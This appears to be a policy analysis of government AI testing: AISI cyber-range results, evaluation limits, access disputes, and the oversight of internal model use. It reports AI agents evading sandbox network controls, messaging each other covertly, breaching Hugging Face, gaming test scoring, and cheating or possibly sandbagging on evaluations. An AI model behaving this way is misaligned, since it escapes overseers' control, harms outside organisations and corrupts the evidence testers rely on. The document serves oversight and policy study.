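GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure fault, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The headline figure of just over five hours was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Its median cost was $168, while GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Models solved the range the first time AISI used it.

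Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen models work this way on its earlier ranges. On a range with a planted weakness, a model might make a lot of progress by matching the weakness to a known technique. On this range, the models had to do some research, which is more like what a skilled attacker does against an unfamiliar company.

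The result also let the government check a developer's claim. Constantin reports that OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber, the top level in its own safety framework, and that AISI said its results supported that rating. Companies have commercial reasons both to play down risks and to boast about capabilities, so a minister has good reason to want an independent assessment.

GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor both have perfect scores on Zero Energy, so the test can't show how much better Astra is, except in speed and cost. A future model could be far more dangerous than either and still score 100%. AISI is planning a version with stronger isolation between parts of the network. AISI also plans to test models from outside the network as well as from inside.

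### Chemistry and biology

Testers can use a cyber range to let a model attempt something close to a real cyberattack. They can't let it attempt a chemical attack, so they test it for knowledge and skills that might help a person carry one out.

DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, many with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They were about 50% accurate overall, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers can't train on the questions, which would raise scores without making the models better at chemistry.

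Someone who knows the right procedure still has to get the materials and make it work in a laboratory, so a minister shouldn't read 67% as a two-in-three chance of making a weapon. The AI Security Institute found that frontier models far outperformed PhD-level experts on its biology questions, but it cautions that knowledge alone isn't equivalent to the help a PhD researcher could give in a lab. It therefore also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and work out why an experiment has failed. These tests come closer to measuring help with the practical work, which is the main obstacle, but they don't show whether a novice could follow the advice.

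### Why a score can be too low

Testers can underestimate a model by stopping it too soon. AISI showed in July 2026 that raising the cap on computing changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field appears to be moving. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The $50 run used about 22 million, assuming the same price per token. A cap of 10 million would probably have cut off all 12 runs before they succeeded, and AISI would have reported that its new network had withstood them. A one-day limit would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs.

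Attackers also have more time than testers. After a model is released, they can spend months improving its scaffolding or steer it by hand when it gets stuck. AISI expects that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve on its Zero Energy results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The developer may also improve the model after launch. Shah (2026) notes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview came only a month after the launch.

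A model might also recognise that it is being tested and hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. Such recognition is possible in practice. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an AI agent, OpenClaw, inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach and learn. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did.

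A model can recognise a test without failing it on purpose, and GPT-6.2 Astra clearly didn't fail Zero Energy. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a concern when a result is reassuring. If a model scores lower than expected on a biology test, for example, testers have to ask whether it couldn't do the task or didn't try. Zvi raised this concern about GPT-6.2 Astra, whose scores on some high-level biology tests had slipped slightly, though he said he was more worried about sandbagging in general. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Until testers have a reliable one, a government should put less weight on a low score than on a high one.

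### Why a score can be too high

Models sometimes succeed by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent gets the answer by a shortcut that the testers didn't intend, its success may be weak evidence of hacking skill. Testers can catch this by reading the record of what the agent did, but a run of many hours produces a very long record.

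Mistakes in the test can also help the model. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. According to Mathur, AISI acknowledged that the models had in effect started from "a position of assumed compromise". They still had no login details and had to defeat the internal defences, but the test didn't measure whether they could get in from outside.

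AISI also had to leave out Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes login secrets harder to steal, because it didn't work well with the virtual machines. The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. It's hard to say whether these last differences made it easier or harder to attack than a real company's network. Real companies have old machines and careless staff, which help an attacker, but they may also have cloud security tools that Zero Energy lacked.

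The absence of human defenders probably matters most. The AI Security Institute has said that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automatic protection on its computers, but nobody was monitoring the alarms. An attacker that sets off many alerts can therefore succeed in the test but fail against a company with a competent security team.

Even a modest defence could greatly reduce an attack's chance of success if it can act at many steps. As a rough calculation, if a 32-step attack always succeeds when nobody is defending, and defenders have a 5% chance of stopping it at each step, it would succeed only 0.95³² of the time, or about 19%.

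But criminals can attack more than one company. If they attack ten similar companies and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%. So the same test result can overstate the danger to one well-run company and still be a fair guide to the danger to a country with thousands of companies. Peter Haigh's comments are consistent with this. He thinks some British networks may already be vulnerable, but he cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, Help Net Security reports.

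Some evidence comes from tests on real systems rather than simulations. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked frontier models to look for errors in the set-up of its own cloud-based research platform. For under £150, one of them found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. AISI reports that its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, set GPT-6 Astra to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular classed as hard and none in its top class. It solved only 30% of the medium ones, so human ideas of difficulty may be a poor guide to what a model will find hard.

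These results suggest that the skills carry over at least partly to real systems. Epoch AI recounts that sceptics responded to the earlier alarm about Mythos Preview by arguing that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch had led to no catastrophe. This was a fair point against panic, but the argument is weaker than it sounds because they made it within weeks of the launch, and the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards that the version in a capability test may lack.

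Safeguards can make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own collection of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's results with safeguards off therefore show the danger from someone who defeats the safeguards, steals the model, or waits for an open-weight equivalent, rather than what an ordinary subscriber can do.

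### "A floor, not a ceiling"

AISI described its Zero Energy findings as a conservative estimate, to be read as "a floor, not a ceiling", The Straits Times reports. The novel behaviour it observed led it to believe that the models could do more than AISI had shown.

This is right about the models' skill under the conditions of the test. A model that has completed a task in 12 out of 12 attempts can evidently do it, and a better set-up could only reveal more skill. That conclusion doesn't depend on a forecast. The same holds for The Last Ones, where even one complete attack would have proved that Mythos Preview was capable of it.

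A model that always wins in Zero Energy could still fail against many real companies, because the starting position was easier than AISI intended and no one fought back. The result therefore doesn't set a minimum level of harm. Nor is it strictly a minimum for breaking into the simulated company from outside, since the router error let the models skip that part. Ministers who hear only the phrase could take it to mean that real attacks will be at least this successful. A more useful briefing would give the conditions in the same sentence as the result: once inside a small network with no human defenders, and with its safeguards off, the model takes over the research systems nearly every time.

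### Who will use it, and when

The expected number of successful attacks in a year is roughly

N × k × g × c × d,

where N is the number of people who would use the model for an attack, k is how many attacks each attempts, g is the chance of getting into a network in the first place, c is the chance that the model can then complete the attack if nobody interferes, and d is the chance that defenders fail to stop it. Zero Energy and The Last Ones measure c. If c doubles and everything else stays the same, the number of successful attacks doubles. But an estimate of N could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and no amount of testing will correct it.

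Testing can help a little in estimating the number of attackers by showing how much expertise an attack requires. AISI has planned studies comparing how well less skilled people complete cyber tasks with an AI model and with only the internet. If novices do much better with the model, the pool of possible attackers is larger. The studies would not show how many of those people want to attack anyone.

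Intelligence agencies are better placed than testers to judge who might use AI in an attack. On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, named China as the state best positioned to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, and judged it highly likely that China had the intent. He also described Russian attempts to get into military networks. Both governments have repeatedly denied such accusations, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. A test of GPT-6.2 Astra could help a government judge how much damage such an attacker might do, but it couldn't have identified China or Russia as potential attackers.

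Testing also cannot predict when an attack will happen. AISI said in May that its evidence did not show when AI would reach particular levels of ability, or how the models would perform against defended companies. Even a perfect forecast of ability would not show when attackers would act, because a state might hold a capability in reserve until a war, while a criminal group might use it immediately.

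Attackers also choose their own tools. The NCSC had seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the attackers combined software made for authorised security tests with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to AI systems. The attacks worked because they were fast, persistent and inexpensive. Attackers who were content with open-weight models did not need the model AISI was testing that November.

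## Voluntary access and legal powers to compel it

AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra in November because OpenAI chose to provide it. Anthropic had withheld a new model from AISI in September, and AISI had no way to compel access.

A government can get access to an unreleased model by consent, by contract or by law. Where access rests on consent, a developer can refuse without breaking any rule. That can still be true after it signs an agreement, if it is free to leave. AISI works by consent. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces a written answer in which Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, described AISI's tests as "voluntary collaboration" and said it had tested more than 30 models.

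A government that buys AI services can make testing a condition of the contract, so a company that refuses loses a customer. But the condition covers only models the government wants to buy, and the company may prefer to lose the sale. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That dispute was about use, not testing, but it shows that a company may refuse a customer's terms even when the customer is its own country's military.

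A developer that refuses access required by law can face a fine or an order to withdraw its product. The European Union has such a law for general-purpose models. Britain and the United States still relied on developers' consent in November 2026.

### The model AISI didn't get

AISI's position had looked strong in June. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The next speaker brought up President Trump's action concerning the same models on 12 June.

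On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. US senators complained about the episode in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) and wrote that the department and the company spent the next 18 days negotiating out of public view.

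On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that American testers received the model before launch but AISI did not, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic's launch announcement limited the model to a set of US organisations. According to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the company added that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

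On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that AISI had left a request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. Later that month Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to Byrne that AISI had not had access to Mythos 5.1. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access, and that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as writing that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". That could be true even if AISI lacked access to a few important models.

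On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The companies had to either refuse their own government's request or delay access for AISI, one of the best-resourced testing bodies in the world.

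A senior US official explained to Politico that the US government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said that the developers were American companies and that this approach had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

The security argument is serious because a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software favours whoever runs it first, and every organisation with early access is another place from which it might leak. Unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos by May, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) cited the case. But the official's word "every" is hard to reconcile with AISI having received Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before release. Either American testers had finished with those models first or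 the policy had exceptions.

The British government publicly answered that the risks "do not stop at national borders". It also had its own systems to repair. Narayan said in the speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* that frontier AI had helped identify and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two government pilots.

Testing in sequence leaves less time for repairs. In the earlier example of a model handed over 30 days before release, the minister had 24 days left after AISI's testing and briefing. If American testers take the first 20 days, she has only four, and an eight-day repair programme finishes four days after the planned release. The harm from a US-first rule is therefore small if the US review is short, and grows with the review's length. The 20 days are invented, because the length of American reviews isn't public.

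On 12 October Narayan announced that Britain had retained AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. He credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra the following month is better evidence that the arrangement worked, at least for OpenAI.

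Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That matches the time between Politico's report and the first news of the reversal, in the Telegraph on 11 October. The gap was 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, and it may have been longer, since Narayan did not list every model AISI was testing.

It is also unclear how much of the problem the White House caused. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 to the American request, and the company's launch announcement is consistent with that. But Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, and The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. If Anthropic had reasons of its own, the White House's reversal would not have removed them.

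Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. The minister said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. Nothing he announced would prevent the White House from making the same request again.

### Washington's agreements with its own companies

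The American centre is closer to the leading developers than AISI is, but it also relies on their consent. Under agreements of 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it early access. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their terms to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that officials drafted the new agreements to be flexible as AI advanced. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with AISI.

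The day before, news had come out that Mythos had prompted the administration to consider a mandatory review of models before release. That prospect may have made a voluntary agreement more attractive, although the companies had presumably started negotiating before the news came out.

Within a month the White House had settled on a voluntary scheme. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, Trump's executive order of 2 June provides for a "voluntary" preview in which the US government sees certain models before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. The order therefore put the US ahead of its allies in access to these models three months before anyone in London complained about Mythos 5.1.

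The deadline for setting up the review process passed in August, MLex reported. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), was still asking Trump to publish the framework. As long as the terms are confidential, outsiders can't tell what the companies have promised, or notice if one stops cooperating.

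Lawmakers had also drafted bills to give the centre a permanent basis in statute, but Congress had passed none of them by the time of the May agreements. If the centre has no statutory basis, a later administration can shrink or redirect it without asking Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to go further than the bills and create an enforcement office in the Commerce Department. The office would fine companies for failing to meet administrative requirements and refer deliberate offences to the Justice Department.

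The June order against Anthropic shows that American "voluntary" access differs somewhat from the British kind. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*. These powers let it keep a model from foreigners but don't give it a right to inspect the model. Still, a developer that has had to switch off its main products within hours will probably be reluctant to refuse if a government asks it to share the next one.

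### What the European Commission can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, a warning about a general-purpose model can lead to a compulsory evaluation. Article 90 allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the developer to supply documents and other information. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

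The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions since 2 August 2026, and it can fine a developer that refuses. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, which includes the largest developers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models.

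So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set of requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluation, and its recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic. The other set went to more than 30 companies and, according to Mondaq, concerned copyright and training data. So the figure of 30 companies, which the press often repeated, is weak evidence of how many had to answer questions on safety.

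The Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). That was at least six weeks after it sent the questions, and longer than the 30-day period in the example above. Information requests are useful for checking whether a company has a proper safety system, but they're too slow to warn anyone about a model that comes out next week.

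Evaluations under Article 92, which the EU has the legal power to compel, would be a closer equivalent of the tests that Britain's AISI already has the staff to run. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building secure environments for these evaluations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission was drawing on recommendations from the 60-member scientific panel. No formal alert from the panel and no compulsory evaluation appears to have become public by early December.

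The right also has a territorial limit. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act applies to developers that place models on the European market, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The Commission may therefore have been no better placed than AISI to demand access to the model.

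### Britain moves towards a law

Ministers long resisted giving AISI legal powers. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered a question about such powers by saying that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By July 2026 the Foreign Secretary had described voluntary commitments as no longer sufficient in a draft speech, according to DIGIT.

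In October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies, test their systems and penalise those that didn't comply. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that the clause could reach a developer in California, who could count as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre relied on its model. Smith opposed the clause, partly because Parliament would have little time to examine it. As late as 17 November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI had no power to compel companies and would need legislation to get it.

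The next day Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for that legislation. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) said that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action "when public and company safety assessments differ". The MPs wanted a new regulator with power to delay or prohibit a release. AISI would stay separate and supply technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

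Australia had announced a similar division of labour on 10 November, with compulsory independent evaluations, a regulator to enforce them and its own institute as technical adviser. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, points out that the government had yet to produce a draft law or a starting date. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham was still asking companies to work with AISI on 30 November and offering them its expertise.

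### Would compulsion make access shallower?

People who prefer the voluntary system can argue as follows:

1. A good test needs more than a copy of the model. Testers also need special versions, advice from the engineers who built it and early word of anything odd.
2. Companies give this help to testers they trust, and from whom they get something useful in return.
3. Under legal compulsion, the company's lawyers take charge and supply what the law requires and no more.
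4. A government that compels access will therefore learn less than one that asks politely.

There is good evidence that testers need this kind of help and that companies sometimes give it. OpenAI built special configurations of its product for AISI and received detailed vulnerability reports in return. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with finding none. The American centre also relies on companies' consent, so consent alone can't explain AISI's success. AISI's skill and standing within government probably matter more.

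A statute can require some of the access that companies give voluntarily. Article 92 already covers source code, and a British law could require access to a version of a model with its safeguards removed. But no law can make an engineer volunteer a concern, so the argument for voluntary access is strongest for informal help.

A legal power to compel access does not necessarily replace cooperation. The Commission has been in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about its test environments while holding the power to fine them both, but it's too early to tell how much the companies will show the Commission. Keeping the regulator apart from the institute, as the British MPs and the Australian government propose, might protect the institute's informal relationship with companies, but only if companies believe that the regulator won't use their candid remarks to testers to penalise them. A rule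 limiting what the regulator may do with such information would help. Piper Alderman noticed that the Australian announcement included no such limit for incident reports.

Smith also warns that regulation could delay British access to new models that defenders need. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Such delays matter when a new model can find flaws that an old one misses. But the figures are weak evidence about the effect of compulsory testing. Britain had no law requiring it, so its 7% must have other causes, and the four-point difference between Britain and the EU could reflect privacy or competition rules.

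### When the findings would hurt

The argument for legal powers is that voluntary access will tend to fail on the models a government most needs to see. A warning matters most when the model is unusually dangerous. A developer that is free to refuse access is more likely to do so for such a model, because a bad finding can delay the launch or lead to an order to withdraw it. The developer's home government may also want to keep the model to itself, at least until it has repaired its own systems.

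The number of completed evaluations, such as AISI's 30 or the American centre's 40, is a poor measure of whether access is reliable. An institute could test 18 of the 20 models that developers release in a year, or 90%, and still miss the only two dangerous ones because the developers withheld them.

The events of September 2026 support the argument only in part. Anthropic considered Mythos 5.1 sensitive enough to restrict to approved partners, and AISI didn't get access. But OpenAI gave AISI pre-release access to GPT-6 Astra, despite rating it "Critical" for cyber. Companies have reasons to cooperate even over dangerous models. They are better off learning about a flaw before a launch than after, and a refusal can be embarrassing. Eight days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges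 AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Embarrassment deters companies from refusing access only if people hear about the refusal. In January 2026 an MP asked which companies had given AISI their latest models before release, and Narayan replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers could publish such a list after each launch without a new law, and this would make refusing more embarrassing.

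Dependence on companies' goodwill could also affect what testers are willing to say, because an institute that annoys a company may not get access to that company's next model. AISI published its alarming Zero Energy results, but they matched OpenAI's own rating, so we can't infer from them what AISI would do if it thought a company's reassurances were wrong just before a launch. A legal right of access would make it less risky for AISI to disagree.

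A British law would do much less to counter pressure from Washington. A developer facing both a British fine and an American export-control order would almost certainly obey the American order. Britain could reduce the damage from a US-first review by agreeing with Washington in advance on how long it may last, or by having the two institutes test together. Without such an agreement, AISI can be sure of testing only the models that anyone can buy or download.

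## Models in use inside companies and models already released

Even if AISI could test every model before release, it would see only a short part of each model's life. Before the test, the developer trains the model and may use it inside the company for months. After release, people use the model in ways testers had no chance to try.

The practice of testing just before launch comes from consumer products. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares it with safety tests for cars and toys, and notes that such tests suit products whose main risk is to the consumer. A car poses little danger before it leaves the factory, but an unreleased AI model may already be running on the company's computers, with tools and possibly internet access.

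### What companies do with unreleased models

Developers use their best models internally for weeks or months of testing and refinement before deciding on a release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Staff also use unreleased models to write software and help with research, including research on the next model.

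Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that this period would become more important. Skilled researchers are an AI company's scarcest resource, so a model that can do some of their work may be worth more to the company as a researcher than as a product. Such a model speeds up work on the next one, which the company then has even more reason to keep to itself. Eventually the most advanced systems might exist only inside companies, while rivals and officials judge progress by the older models on sale. Apollo warned that a model with aims its developers didn't intend could pass them on to the models it helps to build, and that a few people could gain a great deal of power without anyone outside noticing.

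The first part of the argument has held up well, since AI companies now use AI to build their next models, as AISI's directors told Burnham. It's less clear that companies will stop selling their best models, since they need the revenue and have mostly kept releasing them so far. A later commentary by two lawyers makes the weaker claim that the gap between internal and public models "may start to grow". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) adds that developers may run their internal models with fewer safeguards, especially when testing the limits of what a model can do.

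Even a few employees can start a very large number of agents, which weakens the argument a company might make that internal use is safer because only a few trusted people have access.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, and the other was a research prototype that only a small number of employees used. The prototype did most of the damage. A check before release would not have covered it, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

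OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, got around the network controls, and used login details that people had accidentally exposed online to break into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Roughly 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the shared service, and about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

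The agents were trying to do well on the test. OpenAI (2026) initially reported that they had tried to get the solutions. Five weeks later, METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

The dates in the table come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

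| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training runs try to get around network limits, begin leaving one another messages and reach the internet | An OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security alarm goes off, and responders trace it to a hacking test | On-call staff, who advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, shuts the service down, and resumes hacking tests two days later | OpenAI's incident responders |
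| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face, by 16 July at the latest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to discover its own role, and it tells Hugging Face | The two companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Everyone |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found out three days later that its own agents were responsible.

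OpenAI had enough time to prevent the break-in of 11 July. Agents first reached the internet 46 days before it, and the June alarm came 14 days before it. After the alarm of 19 July, OpenAI stopped the tests within about a day. In the terms used earlier, L was at least two weeks and R about a day, so the warning failed because nobody with authority understood it. OpenAI found that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

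The signs are clearer in hindsight. Agents often look for ways around the rules of a test, and AISI has found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations, so the June alarm may have looked like one of many. An outside institute could also have dismissed the same alarm. But pausing a test disrupts so little that it would have been worth doing anyway.

OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails in its products, which it had left out of these tests, would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

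### When governments found out

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the break-in by 16 July. Neither the company nor the police could have known then that the attack came from another company's test. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions Hugging Face, the security firm CrowdStrike, the maker of the compromised software and two research groups, but no government agency. Officials may have heard privately, but they are not known to have learned of OpenAI's role before 21 July, when it became public.

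Ten days later, members of Congress were still trying to get a briefing. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". By September, Congress had demanded key records "to little avail", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. California's attorney general has opened an investigation.

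A law requiring OpenAI to tell a government as soon as it discovered its role in the incident would have given officials about one extra day. By then, OpenAI had already had the evidence for weeks without recognising that there had been an incident. To use those weeks, a government would have needed to know something about the company's internal tests before anything went wrong.

### Three breaches in 141,000 runs

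At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three in which models had reached the internet from test environments run by outside companies and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic blamed the environments' setup and paused those evaluations, The Indian Express reports. The models had been told they were working on an offline simulation, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga.

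Three in 141,000 is one run in 47,000. A government institute that makes ten attempts at a task would have about a 0.02% chance of seeing an event that rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, the institute would need

n ≈ 3 × 47,000 = 141,000 runs,

as many as Anthropic reviewed. The calculation is rough. The rate depended on faulty environments as well as on the models, and the review may have missed some cases. Still, a developer that runs models this often will produce rare misbehaviour long before an outside tester does.

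A company can record a breach without noticing it. Anthropic already held the records of all three breaches but had to search to find them. If a government had asked the company for a list of its breaches before that search, an honest answer would have left these out.

Other cases followed. The Mitiga executive writes that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action during training or evaluation between July and October, and puts the likely total at more than 80. His company sells security services, which is a reason to treat the higher figure with some caution. About half the incidents reached an outside party, including Australia's Medicare portal.

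### What California and the EU can find out

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is one of the few statutes that deal directly with internal use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

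Quarterly summaries are slow compared with the pace of development. If a company starts using a model internally at a random point in a quarter of about 13 weeks and announces it six weeks later, the chance that a summary falls due before the announcement is 6/13, or about 46%. More often than not, the state would receive nothing until after the announcement. Even a well-timed summary might not help much, because the law requires only summaries of assessments, not a list of the models in use or access to them.

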